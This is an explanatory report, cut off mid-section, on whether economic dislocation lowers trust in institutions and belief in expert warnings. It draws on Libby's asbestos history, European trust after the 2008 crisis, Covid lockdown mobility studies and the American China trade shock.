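# Economic Dislocation, Distrust of Institutions and Belief in Expert Warnings about AI

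## What the question asks and how it can be answered

Economic dislocation is a lasting loss of jobs or income concentrated in one place, caused for example by an industry closing or a deep regional recession. People who live through it often trust their governments less, and commentators widely assume that they therefore dismiss expert warnings about disease, the climate and, lately, artificial intelligence. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption in several countries, but they have studied vaccines and climate change far more than AI. Much of the evidence on how dislocated communities respond to AI warnings is therefore inferred from research on other subjects.

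In its simplest form, the question is whether a town's loss of its main employer changes what its people believe when scientists later warn of a danger nobody can see.

Libby, Montana, is a real town of roughly this kind. Its economy depended on timber, with as many as five mills running at once, and the last mill closed in 2002 (Blodgett 2018, *Libby, Montana, tries to shake its 'Superfund stigma'*). A nearby mine for vermiculite, a mineral used in insulation, had closed in 1990. In 1999 newspapers revealed that the mine had spread asbestos dust through the town for decades. Asbestos disease can take 10 to 40 years to develop (High Country News 2000), so healthy residents had to rely mostly on what others said about the danger. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later cleaned 2,600 homes and properties at a cost of more than $600 million (KFF Health News, *COVID Stalks Montana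 Town Already Saddled With Asbestos Disease*).

Some householders refused free inspections and cleaning, even after the EPA declared a public health emergency in 2009. According to Daily Inter Lake's *Cleanup challenged by distrust in government, research*, local people attributed the refusals to distrust of big government, distrust of science, and a wish not to know. A board member of the town's asbestos clinic thought it took people five or six years to believe the research. But the EPA's project manager said only a small share of homes was untouched, and the agency had given people grounds for doubt by working out its methods as it went and cleaning some houses twice. Nobody knows how a similar town with its mills still open would have reacted.

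### Four steps between a warning and a response

"Ignoring the experts" can mean at least four things: not hearing a warning, not believing in the danger, not following the advice, or not accepting the authority of whoever gives it. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) separates most of these in a stage model based on disaster research.

People must first hear a warning, and they can miss it without distrusting anyone. When a tornado approached Saragosa, Texas, English-language radio carried the warnings, but the town listened to Spanish-language stations. People who hear a warning must then decide whether to believe it, asking, in the model's wording, "Is there a real threat that I need to pay attention to?" Lindell and Perry note that people routinely try to keep seeing their surroundings as normal despite evidence that they are not. A tornado's funnel cloud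 and roar help people recognize the threat. Radiation and some toxic chemicals give no such cues, so belief depends more on the messenger's credibility.

Whether people follow the advice in a warning depends on more than whether they believe it. They also consider what they can do, what it costs and whether they have to do it now, and some who want to evacuate have no car or safe place to go. In most disaster research, people who see more risk are more likely to act, though a few studies of long-term precautions found no link.

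Accepting authority is another separate matter. Legitimacy is people's acceptance that a body has the right to make binding rules, even rules they dislike. A very credible or powerful source may get people to evacuate without explaining why, so people can obey a warning without believing it. They can also believe a warning without accepting the rules that come with it. Two Libby men with asbestos-scarred lungs told KFF Health News how they were living through the Covid pandemic. One kept away from town and had not seen his granddaughter in months. The other, who blamed the mine's owner and the state government for hiding the contamination, called the restrictions on events and businesses "nuts", which is a complaint about the rules and not the same as doubting the virus.

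### Kinds of trust, and what surveys ask

Political trust is confidence in parliaments, politicians, parties and governments. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, asks people to rate their trust in the national government from 0 to 10 and counts answers of 6 or more as trust. *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (OECD, 2026) reports that 40% trust their national government and 43% have low or no trust. People trust the courts, police and civil service more.

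Trust in scientists is confidence that scientists are competent, honest and act in the public's interest. Many surveys measure it with one question, such as how much people trust scientists to tell the truth. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) measured it among 71,922 people with twelve questions covering competence, integrity, goodwill and openness to feedback. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Respondents rated scientists' competence highest, at 4.02, and their openness lowest, at 3.33. Surveys usually measure interpersonal trust, the belief that most other people can be trusted, with a single question that offers "you can't be too careful" as the alternative.

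The distinction between political and scientific trust matters because the two vary differently with people's circumstances. OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) reports that 53% of people without money worries trust their national government, compared with 35% of those with them. The gap is 14 percentage points by education, 26 by party, and 47 between people who feel that "people like them" have a say in government and people who don't. Cologna and colleagues found only a very small link between university education and trust in scientists, and little or no credible evidence of one in most countries. The two surveys use different scales, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, a researcher who finds low political trust in a former steel town cannot assume that trust in scientists is low there too. Stafford (2016) describes a survey in which householders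 living on possibly contaminated industrial land had high trust in scientists, but not in property developers, to tell them about the risk.

*What is trust (in science and scientists) and is it in crisis?* (Seyd, 2025) cites evidence that in some countries people's trust in scientists follows their trust in government more closely than their trust in science. It also points out that most surveys measure how much trust people have and miss active distrust. In a 2024 poll of 32 countries, 56% trusted scientists and 15% distrusted them, which leaves a large group in between. Someone in that group may want a second opinion, while someone who actively distrusts the speaker may suspect a trick.

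Discounting a warning means raising one's estimate of a danger by less than a trusting listener would. Suppose two people each put the chance of some harm at 10%. After hearing the same scientist, one moves to 40% and the other to 20%. The second has discounted the warning, which means giving it a smaller likelihood ratio (how much more probable the statement is if the danger is real than if it is not). A third person who moves from 30% to 35% has discounted the warning heavily but is still more worried than the second. A poll that asks only how worried people are today therefore cannot measure discounting. Measuring it requires asking people before and after they hear a warning, or running an experiment in which some people hear the warning and others do not.

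### Measuring dislocation

The change in the unemployment rate is the most convenient measure of dislocation, because governments publish it for small areas. It captures a recession well but misses people who stop looking for work or move away. The rate at a single point in time is harder to interpret. In Lincoln County, Montana, it was 8% in November 2017, about twice the state's rate, fifteen years after the last mill closed in Libby, the county seat.

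Counts of manufacturing jobs lost come closer to measuring the death of an industry, but the result depends on the starting year. *Measuring County-Level Deindustrialization in the United States* follows manufacturing jobs in 2,316 counties over 53 years and sorts the counties into six paths, some with very sharp falls that left little time to adjust. This sorting changes results. Researchers often treat claims under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lose jobs to imports, as a sign of local decline, but those claims affected people's views on investment only in counties that had not deindustrialized.

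Counts of mass layoffs can date a shock to the month, but they miss firms that shrink by not replacing retirees. Indices of distress combine several indicators, such as poverty, vacant housing and adults out of work. Some also include schooling, which makes it hard to tell whether schooling or job loss explains distrust. All of these measures count jobs, money or buildings. *New Perspectives on Deindustrialization as Socio-Economic Disintegration*, from the Society for the Advancement of Socio-Economics, also treats industry as an institution that gave people roles and expectations, and unemployment rates don't measure the loss of these.

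### Why a plain correlation misleads

Suppose a survey finds less belief in a warning in places with more job losses. Those places probably also have older residents, fewer graduates and a different mix of party supporters, and any of these could produce the result. Party differences are especially likely to mislead. Seyd notes that in the United States, Republicans generally trusted scientists more than Democrats did up to 2000, and that the order has since reversed. A Republican-leaning factory county could have looked relatively pro-science in 1990 and anti-science in 2020 without any new economic shock.

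Trust in a town can also fall because people move away, even if nobody changes their mind. If a town has 1,000 adults, 600 of whom trust the government, and 200 of the trusting group leave when the factory shuts, trust drops from 60% to 50%. Researchers can account for this by following individuals as well as places. Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* describes research on the surge of Chinese exports that tracks both the changing make-up of communities and the fortunes of their original workers.

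Another remedy is to compare similar groups. In *Shadow of the Pithead*, Abreu and Jones compare British communities that depended on coal mining in 1981 with others that are just as peripheral economically but have no shared history of decline. Their data come from annual interviews with over 14,000 people, according to the University of Cambridge. Such matching can't account for differences that the researchers didn't match on.

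### Two research designs

Difference in differences compares the change over time in affected places with the change in similar unaffected places. Imagine a country where some towns make shoes and others make biscuits. Cheap imports ruin the shoemakers. Before and after, a survey asks who trusts the national government:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe towns | 50% | 38% | −12 points |
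| Biscuit towns | 56% | 52% | −4 points |

The imports account for 8 points of the 14-point gap in the later survey, because the other 6 points were there already. Trust fell in both groups of towns, but it fell 8 points further in the shoe towns. This estimate holds only if trust in the shoe towns would otherwise have fallen by the same 4 points as in the biscuit towns. Researchers check that by looking at whether trust in the two groups moved together in earlier years. If it did, the assumption is plausible, though not proven.

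An instrument is a feature fixed before a shock that predicts how hard a place was hit. Researchers need one because some causes of a town's unemployment may also affect trust. A corrupt council, for example, may drive away firms that would have hired the shoemakers and also lose the residents' trust. Comparing unemployment and trust directly would then confuse the effect of corruption with that of joblessness. Whether a town made shoes before the imports came has nothing to do with how its council behaved afterwards. If unemployment rose 7 points in shoe towns and 2 in biscuit towns, the industry explains 5 extra points of unemployment and 8 points of lost trust, or 1.6 points of trust lost for each point of unemployment. Economists have used the size of the construction sector in European regions before the 2008 financial crisis in the same way.

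The method fails if the old industry affected trust in some way other than through economic dislocation. For example, if the government had also broken the shoemakers' union that year, researchers could not separate the effect of that on trust from the effect of the dislocation.

Even a sound estimate of this kind measures only the effect on trust. Any effect on belief in a warning that works through trust will be smaller. If the closure turns 8 people in 100 against the government, and this makes each of them 20 percentage points less likely to believe a warning, belief in the town falls by 1.6 percentage points, which few surveys could detect.

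### Five explanations to test

Where dislocated communities do respond differently to experts, at least five things could be going on.

1. The shock itself breeds general distrust. Losing an industry persuades people that those in charge will not protect them, and the feeling spreads from politicians to experts of every sort. Trust should then fall after the shock, and further where the shock was larger. It should fall among graduates as well as labourers, and people should discount warnings on any subject.

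2. Class and schooling do the work. Hard-hit places have more people with little money and few qualifications, who would be just as distrustful elsewhere. Once researchers compare similar people in hit and unhit places, most of the gap should vanish.

3. People take their cue from party leaders. Belief should then follow party more closely than job loss, vary from country to country, and shift when leaders change their line. Cologna and colleagues suspect something like this for trust in scientists, because right-leaning people trust scientists less in some countries and more in others.

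4. People resist warnings that threaten their livelihood. Psychologists speak of motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion suits one's interests or self-image. The same person should reject a warning that would close the mine and accept one about a virus. Fear for a livelihood can also look like disbelief when it is something else. Businesspeople in Libby told the Los Angeles Times, in *Montana Town Still Operating Under Asbestos Cloud*, that they were afraid to voice reservations about the town's place on the federal list of contaminated sites, and one added that many of them had asbestosis too.

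5. People draw reasonable lessons from how institutions treated them. Distrust should then attach to the bodies with a bad record and spare the others. It should also extend to reassurance, an expert statement that something is safe or will turn out well. Pisani-Ferry (2016), in *There's a growing divide between experts and society*, reports a grievance of this kind against economists, who failed to foresee the 2008 crisis and assumed that someone would compensate the losers from their policies.

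Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), the classic account of reasonable distrust, draws on long interviews with sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England. Rain brought down radioactive caesium there after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Scientists and ministers at first dismissed the effects as negligible, but six weeks later the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep. Everyone understood the ban to be for three weeks, until the government extended it indefinitely. The scientists had relied on observations of clay soils, which bind caesium, whereas the acid peat of the hills let it pass back into the grass and the lambs. Farmers who followed the advice to hold on to their animals lost their claim to compensation. When scientists fenced sheep into test plots, the farmers told them that hill sheep lose condition in enclosures. The scientists went ahead anyway and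 later quietly dropped the experiment for that reason.

The farmers came to doubt the scientists on other points too, including where the contamination had come from. A 1957 fire at the nearby Windscale nuclear plant had spread fallout over much the same hills, and officials had been secretive about it. The farmers had mostly learned to distrust reassurance, so their experience could have made them quicker to believe in a danger. Wynne had no comparison group, and the farmers' industry was under threat rather than gone. The interviews show that distrust can grow this way, but not how common it is in places that have lost their work.

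## European regions after the 2008 financial crisis

The financial crisis of 2007–08 and the recession that followed hit some European regions much harder than others. Survey data on trust in these regions go back to 2002, so researchers can track trust from before the crisis until long after it. In March 2020, people across these regions received warnings about COVID-19 within a few weeks of one another. Researchers can therefore check, in the same places, whether economic dislocation lowered trust and whether people whose trust had fallen responded less to the pandemic.

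### What unemployment did to trust

Unemployment in the European Union rose from 7% in 2007 to 11% in 2013. It rose from 9% to 27% in Greece and from 8% to 26% in Spain, while in Germany it fell back after a brief rise. Unemployment varied just as much within some countries. In Italy between 2012 and 2015, it was 6 or 7% in parts of the north and above 20% in Campania, Calabria and Puglia.

Algan, Guriev and colleagues (2017), in *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism*, compared the change in unemployment in each region with the change in votes and trust there. They had unemployment and voting records for more than 200 regions in 26 countries, most with between 800,000 and 3 million people. Their trust figures come from the European Social Survey, which interviews about 2,000 people per country every two years, and cover 186 regions in 24 countries between 2002 and 2014. Greece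 and Italy are missing from the latest rounds, so the averages probably understate how far trust fell. On a scale from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust), the regional averages moved like this:

| Trust in | Up to 2008 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| National parliament | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Politicians | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Legal system | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Police | 0.59 | 0.61 |
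| Other people | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The 0.03 fall in trust in national parliaments is larger than it looks because regions differed little to begin with. It equals about 0.3 standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. Trust in the European Parliament fell by about 0.6 standard deviations. These averages also combine regions that the recession damaged severely with regions it barely affected.

When Algan and colleagues looked at the regions separately, they found that trust in national parliaments, the European Parliament and the courts had fallen further where unemployment had risen further. They did not find this for trust in the police. The link between unemployment and trust in other people was weaker, and in some versions of the analysis it was not statistically significant.

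To isolate the effect of the crisis, the study used construction's share of each region's economy before 2008 as an instrument for the rise in unemployment. Builders depend on credit, and lending collapsed in the crisis, so regions that had built a lot lost more jobs regardless of the quality of their politicians. The results were similar when the study related trust only to the rise in unemployment that construction predicted. The study acknowledges that a region's mix of industries before a crisis is not random. A building boom might, for instance, have drawn in immigrants, whose arrival could itself have changed political attitudes. The study checked immigration and education, and neither seemed to explain the pattern.

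They found that each one-point rise in unemployment increased the vote for anti-establishment parties by 2 to 4 percentage points. The rise in unemployment predicted these votes, but its level did not. By that logic, a region where unemployment went from 5% to 12% would have turned against the established parties, while one where it had always been 12% would have kept its voting habits. Britain's 2016 vote to leave the EU also followed the increase in local unemployment between 2007 and 2015 more closely than the rate in 2015.

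Two details suggest that the loss of trust came from more than individual people losing work. Older people lost more trust than younger people, although the young had suffered more of the unemployment. Algan and colleagues suspect that older people hold more traditional values and react more strongly to economic change. The link between unemployment and distrust was also stronger among people without a degree, which gives some support to the idea that class and schooling matter. But schooling can't fully explain the loss of trust, because these are changes within regions over a few years, too short a time for a region's educational mix to change much.

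According to Algan and colleagues, the link between unemployment and anti-establishment voting was strongest in southern Europe, weaker in the east and north, and largely absent in a central group that included Germany, France and Austria. A shock as large as Spain's may therefore not have the same effect everywhere.

Trust in parliaments fell, but trust in the police held up, which suggests that losing an industry did not make people distrust everyone in charge. They seem to have blamed the institutions they could plausibly hold responsible for the economy, which fits the explanation that people draw reasonable lessons from how institutions treat them. Algan and colleagues did not study whether people also blamed scientists.

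### The country's unemployment, the region's and one's own

*At which level does unemployment affect political trust?* (Azzollini, Şanlitürk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes being unemployed from living in a region with high unemployment, using the same European survey from 2008 to 2018, with 28 countries and 218 regions. Political trust was lower among unemployed people and among people in countries with high unemployment. It was unclear whether high national unemployment made a person's own unemployment more or less damaging to trust.

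Being out of work was associated with a much larger loss of trust in regions where unemployment was usually low than in regions where it was usually high. Azzollini and colleagues explain this by habituation, meaning that people get used to joblessness where it is common. Someone who loses a job where nearly everyone has one may feel singled out and let down, while someone in a region that has had 20% unemployment for years may see it as normal.

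The gap in trust between unemployed people and their employed neighbours can also shrink because the neighbours have lost trust. The fall in trust among older Europeans, who had lost fewer jobs than the young, suggests that this sometimes happens. Azzollini and colleagues measured associations without an instrumental variable, so some of the link between unemployment and distrust may come from traits that make people both distrustful and more likely to be out of work.

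Other research also suggests that national unemployment matters a good deal. In *Trust in Public Institutions over the Business Cycle*, Stevenson and Wolfers found that the countries where unemployment grew most in the same recession lost the most confidence in institutions, especially in government and finance. They found the same pattern across American states, but the effects were much smaller. People may judge a national government more by the national economy than by their own state's. If so, comparing regions will miss part of a recession's effect on trust.

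### How long the distrust lasted

Trust recovered in most of Europe as the economy did. Eurofound's *Trust in Europe bounces back with economic recovery* describes the crisis of trust as largely temporary, but notes that trust in national institutions had not returned to its earlier level in several of the worst-hit countries. A 2023 policy brief from the Delors Centre, a research institute that studies the EU, reports that people with low incomes and little education lost more trust in the European Parliament than others did and had not regained it.

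When Covid arrived, some of the distrust that the recession had caused remained, mostly among the people and places it had hurt most. Two groups of economists then used phone location data to study how distrustful regions responded when governments told everyone to stay at home.

### Trusting regions moved less in the first lockdown

Bargain and Aminjonov (2020), in *Trust and Compliance to Public Health Policies in Times of COVID-19*, studied 233 regions in 19 European countries. They measured movement with Google's data on visits to shops, workplaces, stations and other places, compared with January and early February 2020. They measured trust with the 2016 European Social Survey, as the share of people in a region who trusted politicians more than the average person in their country did. This measure compares regions within the same country, so the result does not simply reflect differences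 between countries such as Sweden and Italy.

People in high-trust and low-trust regions moved around to a similar extent until mid-March. Then the lockdowns began, and visits to shops, restaurants and places of leisure fell by about 35 points on average. The drop was about 5 points, or 14 to 16%, larger in high-trust regions. Trips to work and by public transport followed the same pattern, and people in high-trust regions also spent more time at home. The result held when satisfaction with the government replaced trust in politicians as the measure, and when the data came from a different survey. Visits to grocers and pharmacies, which most governments still allowed, showed no difference between high-trust and low-trust regions.

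The gap between trusting and distrustful regions also widened as rules became stricter. Bargain and Aminjonov take these results to mean that people who trusted politicians followed their instructions more closely. They estimate that if trust had been about a quarter higher, there would have been around 10,000 fewer deaths by 15 April, when Europe had recorded about 90,000. They call the calculation purely indicative because it depends on medical facts that were uncertain at the time.

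Bargain and Aminjonov also looked for the opposite effect, since people who doubt that their government can cope might isolate themselves more than others do, especially before the government imposes strict rules. They report no such effect in the published article. In their May 2020 draft, however, one of the two versions of the test did show low-trust regions cutting their movement slightly more while rules were loose. The effect disappeared when each country was given equal weight, so it may have come from a few countries with many regions.

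### Isolating the distrust that the crisis caused

Trust in 2016 reflects a region's whole history, including events centuries old, so a low score could mean that people lost their trust in 2009 or that they never had much. In *Ask not what your country can do for you*, Aghajanian, Caeiro and colleagues (2023) tried to isolate the part that the financial crisis caused. They expected that its effect on behaviour could go either way. People who had learned that governments fail in a crisis might stay at home and fend for themselves. Or they might go out more, because they did not believe official information about the virus or because, after years of cuts to public spending, they did not expect compensation for lost earnings.

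Their working paper covers 138 regions in 16 countries, without Greece or France, and proceeds in two steps.

1. They estimated how much distrust the crisis had added in each region. As in the earlier research by Algan and colleagues, the instrument was the share of construction in the regional economy before 2008, but they went straight from construction to distrust without estimating unemployment in between. They used about 260,000 survey answers from 2002 to 2018 and a difference in differences, comparing how distrust changed after 2008 in regions with more and less construction.

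2. They used the predicted increase in distrust to explain how far people cut their movement after 15 March 2020, taking that as the common date of lockdown. The equation also allowed for the previous day's movement, the previous day's Covid deaths, differences between countries, and features of the region such as age, education, population density and the share of jobs that people could do from home.

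In the first step, distrust of parliaments, politicians, parties and courts all rose more in regions that had depended on construction. Distrust of the police did not, which agrees with Algan and colleagues. For an index of distrust in institutions the estimate was 3.79 standard deviations, but that figure needs care. It is the effect of construction going from none of the economy to all of it. Construction actually made up about 5% of the average region's economy and ranged from 2% to 11%. One extra percentage point of construction therefore raised distrust by about 0.04 standard deviations, and the most exposed region ended up with about a third of a standard deviation more added distrust than the least exposed. (The working paper's text attributes the full figure to a single percentage point, which is a hundred times too much.)

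Aghajanian and colleagues tested whether the size of a region's construction sector measured its exposure to the crisis. Between 2002 and 2008, distrust moved the same way in regions with a lot of construction and regions with little, once they allowed for differences between countries. The shares of farming, manufacturing and retail in a region's output did not predict any rise in distrust after 2008. Another measure of exposure, based on how many people had low-status jobs and how much the country spent on benefits, gave a similar result to construction.

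They found that distrust of other people also rose more in exposed regions, though by less than half as much as distrust of institutions. Algan and colleagues mostly had not found this difference between regions. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because trust in other people had been improving across Europe before the crisis. That improvement stopped in the exposed regions until around 2016 but continued elsewhere, so average trust could rise slightly even as the hard-hit regions fell behind. The working paper also follows people four years longer and covers fewer countries.

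The second step produced the surprise. People in regions where the crisis had added more distrust stayed at home more during the first lockdown. For each extra percentage point of construction:

| | Extra change after lockdown | Average change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Time at home | +0.3 points | +12% |
| Shops and leisure | −0.6 points | −36% |
| Workplaces | −0.8 points | −29% |
| Grocers and pharmacies | −1.8 points | −14% |

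These effects are modest. Time at home differs by less than 3 points between the least and the most exposed region, though the difference could build up over several days because, in the equation, each day's movement depends partly on the previous day's. The working paper also reports larger figures, such as 7.8 points more time at home for a one-standard-deviation rise in distrust, but the crisis did not raise distrust by nearly that much in any region.

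Aghajanian and colleagues repeated the second step for twelve kinds of distrust, from distrust of parliament to the belief that most people are selfish, and found an effect in the same direction each time. Because they predicted every kind of distrust from the same construction share, the twelve results are one estimate on different scales and count as a single piece of evidence. Interpersonal distrust appears to have the largest effect only because construction changed it least, and the effect is calculated by dividing by that change. With a single instrument, they could not tell which kind of distrust made people stay in, or whether it was distrust at all.

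### Why people might have stayed at home

Aghajanian and colleagues suggest that people in hard-hit regions stayed at home because they did not expect the government to protect them. They call this "taking matters into one's own hands". If so, people would have done much the same without an order. Other evidence also supports the general idea that people protect themselves when they lack trust, but here it would mean that people had learned from the recession to take a danger more seriously when the state was in charge of containing it.

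They considered several other explanations. To test whether hard-hit regions had recovered by 2020 and trusted the government again, so that people there were simply obeying, they controlled for how many years each region took to return to its earlier unemployment rate. The estimate did not change. It also did not change when they controlled for risk aversion, in case living through a crisis had just made people more cautious, or for how distrustful regions had been before the crisis. Using Covid cases instead of Covid deaths made no difference either. They also dropped each region in turn to make sure that no single one was producing the result.

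The standard calculation treats each region as independent evidence, but regions in the same country shared a government and a lockdown. When the researchers accounted for this by grouping regions by country, the estimate became substantially less certain. They consider this test too conservative for so few countries, which is a fair point, but the finding still rests on less independent evidence than 138 regions would suggest.

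Ruling out every alternative would still not directly confirm the preferred explanation. The researchers say their data cannot demonstrate the motive directly, so they looked for indirect support in elections and protests, reasoning that people who felt abandoned by the state would show it in other ways too. Regions where the crisis caused more distrust did vote more for radical-left and populist parties, but not for far-right or Eurosceptic parties. Any increase in protests was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. The voting results show discontent with governments, but not why someone skipped a trip to the shops in March 2020.

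In the working paper, the researchers attributed the extra time at home to people putting their own safety first, as did Aghajanian and colleagues in a 2026 preprint. In the journal version, Aghajanian, Caeiro and colleagues (2026) keep the main finding, that distrust caused by the crisis led to significant falls in movement early in lockdown, but more cautiously call it "consistent with" people prioritizing their own safety. The article's summary no longer mentions voting.

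### How both findings can hold

Bargain and Aminjonov seem to have found that distrustful regions moved more, and Aghajanian and colleagues that they moved less. They can both be right, because a region's level of trust is different from the change in its trust. Suppose there are four regions. In two of them most people have trusted politicians for generations, and in the other two most people never have. The crisis strikes one region of each kind.

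| Region | Trust before the crisis | Trust in 2016 | Extra time at home in lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting, spared | 60% | 60% | 14 points |
| Trusting, hard hit | 60% | 50% | 16 points |
| Distrustful, spared | 40% | 40% | 10 points |
| Distrustful, hard hit | 40% | 30% | 12 points |

The two regions with higher trust in 2016 stayed at home more than the other two, by 15 points to 11. The two regions hit hard by the crisis also stayed at home more than the other two, by 14 points to 12. Both findings hold because long-standing trust and the experience of the crisis have separate effects on behaviour, and because the crisis changed trust by less than the existing differences between regions.

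In the raw figures from the 2023 working paper, regions with high distrust cut their shopping and leisure trips less than others did, as Bargain and Aminjonov would predict. Regions where the crisis had added a lot of distrust cut them more. But the real regions do not divide as neatly as the imaginary ones, because those where distrust rose most were also among the most distrustful before or after the crisis. Nearly all of the extra time at home came from regions with high distrust. In regions with low distrust, the effect of the crisis was indistinguishable from zero.

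The studies also differ in which trips people gave up. Bargain and Aminjonov found that trust mattered for shopping, leisure, work and transport, most of which the lockdowns restricted, but not for trips for food and medicine, as one would expect if people were obeying a rule. In the other study, one extra point of construction was associated with a drop in visits to grocers and pharmacies equal to about an eighth of the average drop, compared with less than a fiftieth for shops and leisure. Fear of catching the disease would give people a reason to skip permitted trips to the supermarket, which obeying the rules alone would not.

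However, phone records cannot show whether people stayed home in the spring of 2020 out of obedience, fear or both, because the rules and the danger of infection both gave them reason to.

### What the two studies leave unreconciled

Aghajanian and colleagues found that people in crisis-hit regions stayed in more than others only under the strictest rules. On an index of strictness from 0 to 100, these regions cut their shopping and leisure trips less than others until the index reached about 70, a level that usually meant closed schools and bans on small gatherings. For trips to grocers, the turning point was about 60. This counts against the self-protection explanation, because if people stayed in because they expected nothing from the government, the effect should have been clearest while the government was doing little.

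The researchers answer that rules were strictest where the epidemic was worst, so fear was also greatest there. That may be true, but then we cannot use the strictness of the rules to separate fear from obedience, since the two rose together. Fines and police checks rose with them, and these work even on people who trust nobody.

The instrument is also open to the usual objection that construction before 2008 may have affected movement in 2020 by routes other than distrust, and there are at least two. The first is employment. The researchers note that firms weakened by the crisis often took people back only on fixed-term contracts. These workers are easy to let go, and those who lost their jobs in March 2020 would have had less reason and less money to go out. The second is tourism, which the working paper does not allow for. Places that built many holiday homes before 2008 could have suddenly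 lost their visitors when the lockdowns began, and with them much of the traffic in supermarkets and parks.

The second possibility has some support, because in the weeks before lockdown people in construction-heavy regions were going out more than people elsewhere, relative to January. Part of their larger drop afterwards therefore came from starting at a higher level. Slightly more than half of their extra increase in time at home only offset this earlier difference.

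Google counted only phones with the location setting switched on. The setting is off by default, and the most distrustful people may have left it off. Aghajanian and colleagues argue that their estimate is therefore too low. That holds if the missing people behaved like the distrustful people who did share their location, only more so. If they instead thought the virus was a hoax, counting them would have lowered the estimate.

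When governments tightened the rules again in October 2020, distrust caused by the crisis no longer made any detectable difference to movement outside the home. Time at home was slightly lower in the regions where the crisis had added more distrust, by about 0.07 points for each point of construction, but that result is only weakly significant. Aghajanian and colleagues suggest that people had by then learned more about the virus and their governments, or had grown tired of official guidance. They treat the autumn figures with caution because people were also reacting to everything that had happened since the spring.

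Timing may best explain why the two findings differ. In March 2020 people knew very little about the virus, and staying at home was a precaution they could take without relying on anyone. By the autumn they were weighing months of official advice, some of which had changed, and the coming vaccine would require them to trust those who made and recommended it.

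## Former industrial areas of the United States and Britain

Most European regions eventually recovered from the 2008 crisis, and much of the lost trust came back. In many factory districts of the United States and Britain, the old industry never returned, so people there have had decades to decide whom to blame. Americans in these places also have a grievance against economists, because in 2000 many of the country's best-known economists assured the public that it would benefit from opening trade with China.

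### What economists said about trade with China

Until 2000 the United States gave China normal tariff terms one year at a time. The Clinton administration wanted Congress to make them permanent as China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO). *Washington Moves Quickly, Learns Slowly on Trade* (Weisbrot, 2000) reports that unions, environmental organizations and citizens' groups objected, warning that more trade with China would eliminate American jobs, lower wages and worsen the trade deficit.

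In April 2000 the White House released an open letter from 149 economists, 13 of them Nobel laureates, supporting China's entry into the WTO. They promised "new opportunities for American businesses, farmers, and workers" and did not mention job losses (USINFO, *U.S. Economists Sign Letter Supporting China's WTO Entry*, 2000). Robert Solow, one of the laureates, acknowledged at the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000) that opening trade "always hurts some small number of people, and hurts them appreciably", but said that the balance of advantages was "not even close". When a reporter asked whether the unions' opposition was valid, Solow said it wasn't, because workers in danger of losing their jobs make a lot of noise while the great majority who gain never notice their gains.

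Solow told the public that some people would lose, but economists misjudged how concentrated the losses would be and how long they would last. According to *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021), most economists believed that if the furniture factories of North Hickory, North Carolina, closed, their workers would move to other industries and places, and the loss would spread thinly over less-educated workers everywhere.

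In *What Economists (Including Me) Got Wrong About Globalization*, Krugman (2019) revisits the 1990s consensus, which he helped to shape, that trade had done little to widen inequality. He writes that economists had studied broad classes of workers, such as people without degrees, and paid little attention to particular industries and communities. He calls this "a major mistake", but adds that nobody could have known how fast trade was about to grow.

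### How large the losses were, and how long they lasted

China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010. Economists call the effect on other countries' industries the China shock. According to Equitable Growth, it eliminated between 1.5 and 2 million manufacturing jobs in the United States from 2000 to 2007, about a quarter of the manufacturing jobs lost in those years. The losses were small relative to the size of the country, but they fell heavily on places that made furniture, textiles and home electronics.

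To measure how hard Chinese imports hit each place, Autor and his co-authors divide the country into commuting zones, groups of counties where people both live and work. They weight the growth in Chinese imports in each industry by the share of local workers who had jobs in that industry beforehand. A zone with many furniture makers scores high and one with many hospitals scores low, even if both later lost jobs for other reasons. They also isolate the import growth that came from China's rising productivity, because changes in American demand could affect local jobs directly.

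Imports from China levelled off around 2010, but Autor and colleagues found lower manufacturing employment, overall employment rates and incomes in the harder-hit zones through 2019, the last year they studied. A fall in the share of adults with any job accounted for 86% of the fall in manufacturing employment, so few people who lost factory work seem to have found other work nearby. Places with few graduates suffered most.

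Equitable Growth reports that by 2013 new jobs in shops, clinics, schools and restaurants had made up for the lost factory jobs in number, though usually at lower pay. Most of the new jobs went to young people entering work, women, Hispanic Americans and immigrants. Existing factory workers mostly stayed in manufacturing until they retired, with weaker earnings than similar workers elsewhere, and became less likely to move away.

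Trust is harder to measure in a former industrial town where the people who suffered the economic loss stayed and others moved in. A poll of the whole town in 2019 would mix the two groups and could miss distrust among the older workers.

Government payments rose modestly in the harder-hit zones but replaced very little of the lost income, according to Autor and colleagues. Most of the extra money came through Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health insurance programmes that mainly serve older people, so it was not aimed at workers who had lost their jobs to imports. The country as a whole probably gained a little from the trade, but average real incomes fell in a substantial number of zones, even on generous estimates of how much shoppers saved.

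Hanson (2026), in *Righting Globalization’s Wrongs*, argues that governments should have aimed help at the affected places themselves. Pittsburgh lost its steel industry after 1970 and rebuilt around health care, life sciences and robotics, but that took more than a generation, and many other industrial towns have not rebuilt.

A furniture worker who had heard both sides in 2000 would have found the unions closer to the truth about his own town. He would have had good reason to give less weight to the next economist who told him that a trade deal was safe, but he would have learned nothing about virologists or climate scientists. It is unknown whether workers in these towns came to doubt economists or extended that doubt to other experts, because research on the China shock measured jobs, incomes and politics but not opinions of economists.

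### What the China shock did to politics

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, used the same measure of exposure to study television, political donations and elections. They compared a zone that ranked higher than three-quarters of the others in exposure with one that ranked higher than only a quarter. The results for the harder-hit place were these:

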